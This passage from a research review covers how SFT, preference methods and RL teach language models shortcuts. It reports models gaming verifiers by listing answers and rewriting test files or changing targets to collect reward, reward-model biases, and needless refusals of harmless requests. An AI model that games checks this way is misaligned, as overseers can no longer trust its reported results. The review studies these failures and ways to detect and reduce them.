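A language model that imitates worked solutions can make a similar mistake. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems in which a program can check every step. Each training question asked for the quantity at the end of the chain of calculations. A model could therefore reach the answer either by working out what the question needed or by ignoring the question and calculating everything leading to the end.

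They then kept the text of each problem but asked about a different quantity. On problems that originally needed 20 operations, the share of correct answers with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. In versions with more irrelevant information, it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Between 89% and 97% of the unnecessary quantities the models computed were on the route to the usual endpoint, compared with 18% to 28% of those available. The models had clearly learned the shortcut, but it was weak, since they still answered 87% of the standard re-asked problems correctly and usually left out the extra steps.

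Another experiment paired each training problem with the solution to an unrelated one. The model copied the form of a solution and never wrote a valid one, but it still gave the right answer to 82% of problems like those in training. A model trained on answers alone got 88%, so the irrelevant text did nothing useful. The easier problems hid the weakness, which showed on problems with 20 operations. There, training on valid solutions gave 83% accuracy and training on unrelated ones gave 17%, about the same as always answering zero.

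Studies disagree about how much the content of the reasoning matters. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, 2025) found that models trained on corrupted reasoning did about as well as those trained on correct reasoning, and better on out-of-distribution tasks. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), which kind of reasoning worked better varied between question-answering datasets.

Models can also pick up poor habits from correct solutions. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, had DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b solve the same 500,000 or so mathematics problems, kept only solutions with correct answers, and trained four student models on each set. The students trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions reached a training loss of 0.2 to 0.3, compared with about 0.6 for those trained on gpt-oss's. But all four had lower average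 scores than their gpt-oss counterparts, by 5 points for three students and 21 for the fourth.

The losses aren't directly comparable, because some text is easier to predict. A more useful finding is that DeepSeek-R1 often started new approaches without following them through, and its student models learned to do the same. Removing the training solutions with the most abandoned approaches raised scores by up to 5.5 points on one benchmark and 3.6 on average.

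### Which failures would RL share?

RL is likely to help when running the model in its training environment would expose the shortcut. A car that relies on the brake light fails to stop, which earns a low reward in RL but never occurs in the driver's recordings. The same goes for repeating the last action and for getting stuck against an obstacle. DAgger shares this advantage because it also trains on the model's own behavior.

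Running the model wouldn't expose the robot's viewpoint shortcut, because the shortcut earns full reward as long as each task keeps its own viewpoint. The same is true of the shortcuts that rely on fixed card values or on questions that always ask for the endpoint. This is a prediction about RL, since Xing and colleagues didn't compare training methods. Valmeekam provides some related evidence. GRPO made answers more accurate but didn't make the reasoning more valid, presumably because a reward for the answer didn't favor valid reasoning.

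More varied training data can improve imitation learning without any reward. *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (2026) analyses a simplified model that imitates the steps of an algorithm for fitting lines to data. When trained on enough different tasks, the model can correctly carry the algorithm on for more steps than the demonstrations contain.

RL can also pick up causal confusion from a learned reward. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes three robot tasks in which reward models relied on the wrong features even when trained on many human preferences.

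When a language model answers a single question, nothing it writes can change the prompt. Training it on its own answers therefore doesn't break a correlation between a misleading cue in the prompt and the right answer. The brake-light problem can arise only from text the model has already written or, when it works as an agent, from the results of its earlier actions.

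## Which method resists a misleading cue planted in the training data?

As of December 2026, no published study seems to have compared SFT and online RL using the same starting model and the same planted misleading cue. The closest study compares SFT with two methods that learn from a fixed set of good and bad answers, and neither approach does better on every task. Other studies plant a cue and train only with RL. They show that models readily learn to rely on a cue that usually goes with reward, and that RL can remove a model's reliance on a cue that predicts nothing.

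The card game experiment, in which each king has a fixed value, is close to the missing experiment, but its RL models had some SFT before RL.

### DPO and KTO

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on preference pairs, starts from the formula for the best policy, π*, under a KL penalty. Solving that formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

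DPO treats the model in training, π, as the best policy for some reward, known as its implicit reward. The Z term again cancels when DPO compares two answers to the same prompt. With h(y) = β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), y₊ for the preferred answer and y₋ for the rejected one, the loss is

DPO loss = −E[log σ(h(y₊) − h(y₋))], where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Before training, h is zero for both answers and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.693. Suppose β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer while halving that of the rejected one. The difference in implicit reward is then 0.1 × ln 4 ≈ 0.14, and the loss falls to about 0.626.

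Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains on individual answers labeled good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs. Training pushes the implicit reward of good answers above a shared reference point and that of bad answers below it.

Both methods make bad answers less likely, as GRPO does, but neither is online RL. *DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a paper on safety training, classifies DPO as off-policy because its preference data exists before training starts, whereas PPO and GRPO sample new answers during training.

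The choice between DPO and online RL affects which shortcuts a model can learn. Suppose every preferred answer in a dataset contains a date and no rejected answer does. DPO can lower its loss by making dates more likely, and the data contains no wrong answers with dates to discourage this. Under online RL, the model would sometimes write a wrong answer with a date, and a verifier that checks correctness would reject it.

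More pairs of the same kind don't solve the problem. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways DPO comes to rely on an irrelevant feature. Preferred answers may have more of it, as with the dates, or it may vary with real quality and so partly predict the winner. Both depend on where the pairs come from, not on how many there are. One remedy is to add ties, pairs of equally good answers that differ only in the irrelevant feature, and to pick the winner of each at random.

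### SFT against preference methods

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared SFT, DPO and KTO on training data with planted cues. They trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on nine datasets, with the cue in either 10% or 90% of the examples, for a total of 162 trained models. The tasks were answering questions about a document, solving school mathematics problems and following instructions such as a word limit.

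In some datasets, the researchers added an irrelevant trait, such as a date or a particular word, to the correct answers but not to the rejected ones. Other datasets covered only a narrow part of the task. In one mathematics dataset, every correct answer was between 1 and 5 because the researchers had added a last step to the problems. One question about baseball cards, for example, ends by asking the model to divide the result by 20. In one document dataset, every preferred answer was "no answer".

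SFT did better than DPO and KTO on most of the document questions. On the sets with a planted word or date, it often scored about 0.40 to 0.48, compared with 0.30 to 0.34 for the other two. In mathematics, DPO and KTO beat SFT at both cue levels. All three methods did badly on most of the instruction tasks.

These scores are a poor measure of resistance to the cue, because they also reflect how well each method teaches the task. The change in accuracy between 10% and 90% is a better guide, and it partly reverses the ranking. Shuieh and colleagues report that SFT was more accurate on document questions but had sharper drops. In the mathematics set with answers from 1 to 5, more planted examples modestly lowered accuracy for the preference methods and sometimes raised it for SFT.

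The tests also scored only whether answers were correct, not how often they contained the planted word or date, so a model could add a needless date to every answer without lowering its score. The methods didn't receive quite the same cue, either. SFT learns only from the good answers, so a date is just part of the text to imitate. DPO and KTO also learn from bad answers without dates, which makes the date a sign of correctness.

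*Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features* (2025) used SFT and DPO to train models to give the same correct answer whether or not a retrieved document contained irrelevant changes. SFT worked better than DPO on data like the training set but worse on a different kind of data.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known case of RL learning a planted cue comes from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs through a level to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents from scratch with the coin always at the end of the level (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). When the coin appeared in random places, the agent still ran skilfully to the end, according to *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar,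 2026). The reward had been correct in every training level, but getting the coin and reaching the end had always coincided.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studied agents trained with PPO in the same game and found evidence suggesting that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) checked in its own test environments that agents which missed the true goal were still pursuing the mistaken one competently.

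Unlike an agent trained from scratch, which starts with no knowledge of coins, a language model already represents many features before fine-tuning. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), Cruz, Pona and colleagues tested whether this matters. They used PPO to train GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue film reviews. The reward favoured positive text if the prompt had a target feature and negative text if it didn't. In one task, the target was a rating above 6 out of 10 and the cue was the word "review" in front of the rating.

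When the cue and the target always occurred together in training, the models tended to rely on whichever was easier to detect from GPT-2's internal activity. The models learned to ignore the cue from prompts that had the cue but not the target, and they needed more of these prompts when the target was harder to detect. In three tasks, ordered from the easiest target to the hardest, these prompts had to make up 1%, 5% and 50% of the training data. Even then, the models often failed on prompts with only the target, so they hadn't necessarily learned the intended rule.

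An earlier study by Lovering and colleagues found the same preference for easily detected features under SFT. This is some evidence that RL and SFT share the bias, but the studies used different tasks. Cruz and colleagues noticed that when the target feature was hard to detect and there were many counterexamples, the RL model wrote negative text for every prompt, an error that was much smaller in the SFT study. If half the prompts have only the cue, and the rest are split evenly between both features and neither, negative text is right 75% of the time. The RL model may have learned to always write it because that is an easy way to get most of the reward.

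### A tag that triggers needless searches

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted cues in the training data of a language model that could search the web or run Python code. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually call for code. An irrelevant tag appeared on every factual question and on none of the mathematics problems. The reward depended only on the final answer.

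They then gave the model mathematics problems with and without the tag. The problems came from DeepMath, which was also the source of the training problems, and from GSM8K, an easier set that the model hadn't trained on.

| Tag on the factual questions | DeepMath: searches with / without tag | GSM8K: searches with / without tag | GSM8K: accuracy with / without tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label naming a web index | 22.6% / 2.7% | 40.1% / 0.9% | 83.0% / 84.4% |
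| Instruction to mark the final answer | 23.4% / 1.7% | 9.5% / 0.0% | 81.6% / 93.4% |
| The label "reference" | 9.5% / 1.8% | 21.3% / 1.2% | 86.4% / 89.2% |

The web-index label alone raised needless searches on GSM8K by 39.2 percentage points. RL created this behavior, since on the same tagged problems the untrained model searched at most 0.4% of the time and a model trained without tags at most 3.9%.

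The reward didn't penalize the habit because no mathematics problem in training had a label, so the mistake couldn't occur there. Even if some had been labeled, the model could often have searched needlessly, ignored the results, answered correctly and received the full reward. When GSM8K problems carried the web-index label, the model searched on 40% of them, but its accuracy was only 1.4 points lower than without the label.

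Placing tags, such as a line from a Python script, on the mathematics problems instead caused little needless use of Python on factual questions. Yang and colleagues think this is because the model never got better at the mathematics. During training, its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on DeepMath. If training doesn't change how the model uses Python, the model has little new behavior to associate with the tag.

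They also swapped the tags to test whether their meaning mattered. Code-related tags on the factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points, although the model learned to search well. Search-related tags on the mathematics problems again had almost no effect on the use of Python. So the shortcut appeared only when the model had learned to use a tool and the tag's meaning fitted that tool. The second condition fits the idea that RL favours features that are easy to learn, since the model presumably already associated "web index" with searching.

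The shortcut also depended on how reliably the tag predicted the question type. For the instruction to mark the final answer, Yang and colleagues varied the share of tagged questions that were factual.

| Tagged questions that were factual | Extra searches on DeepMath | Extra searches on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 points | 9.5 points |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
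| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The shortcut largely vanished at 70%, even though the reward still never directly penalized searching. This was probably because this particular shortcut lowered accuracy, as the GSM8K scores suggest, so tagged mathematics problems gave the model some incentive to drop it. The exact threshold is uncertain because each setting had only one training run of 30 steps.

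As a remedy, the researchers had another language model judge whether each tool use was necessary, and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary one. Needless searches fell to 0.3% or less in every test, and accuracy on GSM8K stayed around 90%. Tagged mathematics problems were presumably still missing from training, so the penalty may have worked by making the model more reluctant to search in general. The results with this reward cover only mathematics, so they don't show whether the model still searched when a factual question required it.

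The study did not include an SFT model for comparison. The tag would also appear only next to searches in good demonstrations of the same 1,000 questions, so there is no obvious reason to expect an SFT model trained on them to do better.

### Hints that are usually right

*Of Chains and Gains* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly how RL affects a model's reliance on a cue. The researchers used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model to rate picture quality, rewarding ratings close to the average human rating. Each prompt included a cue, such as a preliminary rating of 4.50 or 1.50, or a neutral sentence that appeared either once or eight times. In one version of the training, the cue matched the picture's quality about 90% of the time. In the other, the researchers shuffled the cues so that they did not predict quality.

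The table shows how well the model's ranking of the pictures agreed with people's. A score of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is none, and a negative score means the order tends to be reversed.

| Cue | Training | Cue matches quality | Cue reversed | No cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary rating | None | 0.823 | −0.315 | 0.613 |
| Preliminary rating | RL, shuffled cue | 0.814 | 0.817 | 0.820 |
| Preliminary rating | RL, cue 90% right | 0.878 | −0.011 | 0.760 |
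| Repeated sentence | None | 0.591 | 0.637 | 0.613 |
| Repeated sentence | RL, shuffled cue | 0.822 | 0.825 | 0.823 |
| Repeated sentence | RL, cue 90% right | 0.891 | 0.594 | 0.827 |

The starting model already followed the preliminary rating. Changing that rating from 1.50 to 4.50 for the same picture raised the model's own rating by 0.82 points on average. This effect fell to 0.007 points after RL with shuffled cues and rose to 1.37 points after RL with cues that were usually right. RL thus removed an existing shortcut when using it did not increase reward, and strengthened it when it did.

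Even an ideal learner would have used the cue to earn reward, because judging a picture is uncertain and a hint that is right nine times in ten adds information. SFT on the same ratings would create the same incentive, though Li and colleagues didn't test this. Relying on the hint also made the model worse at ranking pictures without any cue. It scored 0.760, while the model trained on shuffled hints scored 0.820.

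### When the correct option is always A

Mishra and colleagues planted a cue in the training data by turning school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions where the correct answer was always option A. They trained ten models on these questions with GRPO, then tested them on 135 new questions with the options shuffled.

Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time and got about 26% right, roughly what guessing would give. After the same training with shuffled options, it chose A 33% of the time and got about 67% right. Llama-3.1-8B also came to choose A on 94% of questions. Larger Qwen2.5 models trained with the same reward kept high accuracy and a low rate of choosing A.

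Many models could still do the mathematics. In one example, Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that one drink cost $2 more than another, then chose option A, which was $3. In 66% of cases, a stronger language model judged that Qwen2.5-3B's reasoning supported the correct answer but its choice was wrong. A stricter check, which looked only for the right number in the reasoning, found this mismatch in 19% of cases.

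The habit of choosing option A sometimes spread to unrelated questions. In one prompt about choosing a career, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose to earn money by killing people in 84% of samples when that was option A, and never when it was option B. After 200 more steps of RL with shuffled answers, the model still chose killing people in 70% of samples when that was option A.

The training schedule may have favored the shortcut. In the first stage, the models had to answer with a letter alone, and only later stages let them reason. Answering A is easier than solving a word problem without writing anything down, so the models probably started learning the shortcut first.

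The resistance of the larger Qwen models is compatible with Yang and colleagues' finding that shortcuts formed only where the model was competent, because the two shortcuts relate to skill differently. Always choosing A replaces solving problems, so a model that can already solve them has less need of the shortcut. The needless search in Yang and colleagues' study misapplies a skill that the model must acquire first.

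### Cues that nobody planted

Some studies compare SFT and online RL on shortcuts that were already in the data. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with SFT and with GRPO, an online RL method, then tested each version on the answer options without the question. Both versions beat chance on every dataset, and GRPO's scores were not much higher than SFT's. These scores probably overstate how much either version relied on shortcuts, because a model can beat chance by inferring the missing question as well as by using superficial patterns.

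*Correlation or Causation* (2025) measured how much accuracy dropped on a variant of a mathematics test designed to expose reliance on irrelevant features. RLVR after SFT made the drop smaller. This suggests that RL can reduce this reliance, but the study didn't plant the features in the training data.

Results on needless refusals are mixed. Safety training can teach a model to refuse harmless requests that contain words such as "exploit". Liu and colleagues measured how often three models refused, averaged over three sets of harmless requests.

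| Starting model | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 48.7% | 74.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 45.0% | 42.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 43.0% | 34.0% |

The two methods used different training data, so even a consistent difference would have been hard to interpret.

SFT and RL can each make a model more sensitive to a cue that is absent from the training data. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) studied prompts that point to a wrong answer, for instance by adding "I think the answer is B." Fine-tuning a Llama base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples was enough to make it follow such cues in chat format about as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples. In two public training pipelines, a final RL stage after DPO increased the cues' effect in 12 of 13 tests. The exception was a 70-billion-parameter model that RL had barely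 changed. Neither pipeline included a matching run with more SFT instead of RL, so the increase doesn't show that RL is worse than SFT.

In theory, RL might also do better with typical training data, because its prompts can include more examples on which a shortcut fails. *RM-R1* (2025), a paper on reward models that reason before scoring, points out that SFT data often comes from a strong teacher, with the low-scoring examples removed. This can leave few examples on which the shortcut fails. Suppose it fails on 1% of the SFT examples but on 10% of the more varied prompts used for RL. Abandoning the shortcut would then improve the SFT objective by only about 1 point, but raise the average reward by 10. This advantage disappears if both methods train on the same prompts.

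## What happens when the reward accepts the shortcut?

If the reward accepts a shortcut, more RL usually makes the model rely on it more, as long as the model sometimes finds the shortcut and it works on many problems. Without a shortcut that works so widely, a faulty verifier can do little harm. In one experiment that changed only the verifier, a stricter one prevented the shortcut. In another, two models that didn't learn to cheat under RL alone did so after imitating a dataset in which about 1.2% of the examples showed cheating.

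A model loses no reward by taking a shortcut that the verifier accepts, and it may earn more than it would by doing the task as intended, which sometimes fails. By contrast, following a misleading cue in the prompt lowers reward whenever the cue is wrong. Even the needless searches in *Spurious Tool Use* had to end in a correct answer.

Suppose a model starts with a 50% probability of using the intended method and a 1% probability of using a trick that the verifier always accepts. In the idealized race between strategies, the trick becomes more likely than the method after ln(50)/(1 − s) units of time, where s is the method's success rate. This happens sooner on harder problems, after about 4.9 units if the method solves 20% of them, compared with 78 if it solves 95%. A KL penalty can limit how far the model moves from its starting point, but the trick still earns full reward.

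### Listing the answers instead of finding the rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) tested models on logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars, states which trains go east and which go west, and asks for a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car." The verifier checks whether the rule sorts those same trains correctly.

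Some models wrote a list ("train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east," and so on) instead of a rule. The list sorts every train correctly, so it passes.

To detect such answers, the researchers checked every answer again after renaming the objects. "Train0" might become "t1" and "car0" become "c1", while colours and other properties stayed the same. A rule about red cars still works, but a list of trains fails because its names no longer match any train. An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes the original check and fails the renamed one. The test uses only the model's answer, so it also works on models whose weights and reasoning are secret.

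The puzzles had 20 levels of difficulty. Across all models, Helff and colleagues counted 40 shortcuts at levels 1–10 and 458 at levels 11–20. GPT-5-mini also took more shortcuts when it reasoned for longer, with 0 at low effort, 32 at medium effort and 84 at high effort. (The paper's detailed results add up to 41, 459 and 83, which changes nothing important.)

| GPT-5-mini's effort | Puzzles solved with a real rule, levels 11–15 | Levels 16–20 | Shortcuts, all levels |
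|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 26% | 8% | 0 |
| Medium | 50% | 23% | 32 |
| High | 74% | 44% | 84 |

Helff and colleagues suggest that models may use extra computation to find shortcuts. But with the extra computation, models also produced many more real rules, and at levels 16–20 real rules increased more than shortcuts did.

None of the eight models in the study that were known or presumed to lack RLVR took the shortcut, and Helff and colleagues conclude that the behavior is specific to models with RLVR. But the comparison is confounded because the models also differ in size, training data and length of reasoning, and OpenAI's training methods are not fully known. The three Ministral models, which reason but had no RLVR, wrote valid logic only about half the time, so they had fewer chances to pass by any route. GPT-5-nano alone produced 368 of the roughly 500 shortcuts, while the larger GPT-5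 produced 4. Two OLMo-3 models trained with RLVR produced none. A later version of the larger OLMo-3 model, with a longer RLVR run, produced 13, which is somewhat better evidence that RL was responsible.

The training experiment is much more convincing. The researchers ran about 500 steps of RLVR on two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model, changing only the verifier. One copy earned its reward from the original check and the other from the check with renamed objects. The maximum reward was 10.

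With the original verifier, the model's scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250. After that, the original score kept rising while the renamed score levelled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points. With the stricter verifier, the gap stayed near zero throughout. So the model learned the shortcut because the original verifier rewarded it. The experiment covers only one model and one kind of puzzle, and it has no SFT run for comparison.

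### Which errors a model can exploit

Every verifier makes mistakes. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, an October survey of 58 studies, conclude that the damage depends more on the structure of a verifier's errors than on their rate.

Random errors show why. Let a be the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer, and b the chance that it rejects a right one. On average, a right answer earns 1 − b and a wrong one earns a. The difference is

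J = 1 − a − b.

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the training signal depends on this difference, J. (Dividing by the standard deviation adds a further factor.) If the verifier reverses 40% of its verdicts at random, J is 0.2, so the signal is a fifth as strong but still points towards right answers. In one study in the survey, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 with the reward reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% when there were no errors. But a positive J doesn't guarantee improvement. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were reversed.

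A model can learn to trigger a verifier's errors if they are systematic rather than random. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers with a verifier that also accepted any wrong answer containing a particular word. According to Gupta and Joshi, 85.6% of answers were correct with a perfect verifier, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python".

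When the reward accepted "Certainly", the models opened with that word and then mostly did the arithmetic properly. They stopped improving once every answer passed, because every advantage was then zero. When the reward accepted "python", the models wrote some code and made up the number it would print. Reward strengthened both the word and the habit of doing this instead of the arithmetic.

How often a trigger appears at first and how much it raises the reward also matter. A trigger that worked only half the time was not worth exploiting. But training could collapse even when the verifier made very few mistakes at the start.

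Another of their comparisons more cleanly separates the effect of which wrong answers a verifier accepts from the effect of how many it accepts. Accuracy levelled off when the verifier accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer, but could collapse when it accepted them on only one side, even though it then accepted fewer wrong answers. Presumably a model does best by aiming at the right answer when near misses on both sides pass, but by aiming toward the accepted side when only one does.

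### Leaky tests that did little harm

Egashira and colleagues planted their errors, whereas *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied errors already present in MBPP, a widely used set of short Python programming tasks. Each task has about three tests, and some wrong programs pass them. A later project, MBPP+, added about 105 tests per task.

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 tasks. Five runs used the original tests as the reward, and five used the extra tests. Each run lasted 400 steps, and everything else was the same. In July 2026, before collecting the data, Zhang preregistered the main comparison and its threshold: a gap of less than 1.5 points on new tasks would count as small.

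The original tests were leaky and inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but they hardly affected what the model could do. On new tasks, the model trained with the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher than the one trained with the original tests, with an upper confidence limit of 0.75 points.

Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and found that 47.57% were wrong. Most of the others failed for reasons such as faults in the extra tests, inputs the task didn't allow, or time limits.

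The more likely reason is that the model had no general trick to learn. A wrong program that passes one task's tests is no use on the next task. On the task with the most persistent errors, the 55 genuinely wrong programs were all different. The untrained models also made the same kinds of mistakes, which suggests that RL rewarded existing errors without teaching new ones. When right and wrong programs in a group both passed, they received the same advantage, so RL did not favour the wrong ones.

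Training still sometimes favored incorrect programs. In about 12% of the groups with at least one pass, every passing program failed the extra tests, so the whole positive advantage went to those programs. This share didn't grow during training. Runs of 800 steps on two other models showed no growth either, though only one had enough data to detect a modest rise. All the models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger model might find a trick that these missed.

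A developer can predict which tasks will produce false rewards before training starts. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and, among those that passed the original tests, measured the share that failed the extra ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false rewards during training. Repairing the tests for the 18 worst tasks would remove about half of the false rewards.

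The survey's conclusion fits all these experiments, but it is based on a narrow set of models. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. Only seven tested a defence against exploitable errors during RL, each on one task or a few models.

### When imitation supplies the trick

The model also has to find a trick before RL can strengthen it, and imitation can help the model find one. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in two Python files. The model had to fill in one file with an expression that reached a target number, and the other file contained the test. The model could edit both, so it could earn the reward by solving the puzzle, changing the target to something easier, or rewriting the test so that it always passed. The researchers separately checked each answer against the original puzzle, but didn't use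 this check in training.

With RL alone, only two of eight models learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzle.

Khalifa and colleagues then gave those six models a round of SFT before RL. They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, passed by cheating. They got in by accident, because o4-mini sometimes rewrote the test when it couldn't find a solution, and the filter only checked for a pass.

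After SFT, the models almost never cheated. During RL, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B came to cheat on 80% to 90% of attempts, and they solved fewer puzzles honestly. Llama-3.1-8B still hardly cheated, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

Even so few examples could matter. If a model cheats in 1.2% of its attempts, a group of eight includes at least one cheat about 9% of the time. If the other seven attempts fail, GRPO gives the cheat an advantage of about 2.65.

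The way the models cheated also points to imitation. After SFT and RL, Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the test, as o4-mini had done. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to cheat through RL alone, changed the target instead. These are different models, so the comparison is only suggestive. A better test removed the cheating examples before SFT and repeated the same RL on Qwen2.5-7B. Cheating then stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, more than under any other remedy tested.

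Some of the resistance in other models came from the small share of cheating examples. Llama-3.2-3B, one of the two models that stayed below 20%, reached about 80% when Khalifa and colleagues used a smaller dataset. It did so whether 5%, 10% or 20% of the dataset was cheating examples, though the rise started sooner with a larger share.

The cheating carried over to HumanEval, a set of programming tasks that wasn't part of the training. Among programs that passed the visible tests, the table gives the share that another language model judged to be cheating.

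| Model | Before fine-tuning | After SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% |

Qwen3-8B's cheating rate was 3% after SFT and 17% after RL, so most of its increase came from RL. The models also cheated in a new way, by copying expected outputs from the visible tests into their programs, which suggests that they had learned something broader than how to rewrite a test file. The judge's agreement with human labels was only moderate to substantial, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had also learned to cheat through RL alone, so its result is weaker evidence about SFT.

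The cheating is hard to attribute to SFT or RL alone. For Qwen2.5-7B, RL on the faulty reward didn't produce it without the bad examples, and SFT on the bad examples produced almost none without RL. A developer who tested the model after SFT but before RL would have found little wrong. The faulty check contributed at both stages, because it selected the SFT examples and determined the RL reward.

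Correcting the reward during RL also reduced cheating. When the researchers subtracted part of the reward each time they detected cheating, Qwen2.5-7B cheated in under 20% of its attempts and kept improving at the puzzle. The largest penalty also lowered its cheating rate on HumanEval from 38% to 15%. Instructions not to edit the tests reduced cheating faster, but they also reduced honest performance, which fell to zero under the stricter version.

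### Shortcuts in learned reward models

For many tasks, no program can check the answer, so developers use a reward model trained on human preferences. Its usual loss is the DPO loss with the reward model's score in place of the implicit reward, so, as in DPO, training can lower the loss by using any feature that is more common in preferred answers. If people tend to prefer longer answers, the reward model may reward length itself, and RL then makes the policy's answers longer whether or not they are better.

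*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) found that an ordinary reward model's scores correlated strongly with length, and to some extent with tone and with flattery of the user. Relying on such features can make a reward model less accurate than random guessing. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested an ordinary 4-billion-parameter reward model on difficult pairs of answers where superficial features are a poor guide, and the model chose the better answer only 41.3% of the time.

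*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, a method that tries to separate shortcut features from quality. It splits the reward model's internal representation of an answer into two parts and uses only one of them to compute the score. A second network is trained to predict people's preferences from the other part, while the reward model is trained to make those predictions fail. This pushes information about quality into the part that determines the score. Another term in the loss discourages that part from carrying anything else.

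To test it, they added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. If the additions were independent, only one answer would contain the phrase in 68% of the pairs, and it would be the preferred answer in 94% of those. They then tested the reward models on data where the phrase was equally common among preferred and rejected answers. Training on the altered data instead of clean data lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by 11.4 points and CausalRM's by 1.7.

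The benefit carried over to the policy. In a separate experiment on mathematics, the policy solved 54.5% of GSM-Hard problems before RL. RL with the ordinary reward model lowered this to 50.3%, while RL with CausalRM raised it to 71.0%, slightly above the 70.1% reached with the best earlier remedy. The ordinary reward model in this experiment tended to score shorter answers higher, so the direction of a length bias can depend on the data.

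Correcting a reward's length bias can create the opposite bias. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), a learned reward initially gave higher scores to short answers, and RL made the policy's answers 35.2% shorter. With the full correction for length, the answers became 33.6% longer, and neither change meant that they were more correct.

Penalizing one feature can also shift the training pressure to another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) added a length penalty to GRPO training of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Without the penalty, its confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels.

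A test of the reward model on a fixed set of answers can miss this, because RL produces answers unlike those in the set. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score from such a test can show whether a bias was removed or moved elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. They reviewed 30 published remedies, and none reported enough evidence to rule out that the bias had moved. They advise optimizing at least two different policies against the corrected reward, then measuring how the length, confidence, flattery and correctness of their answers change.
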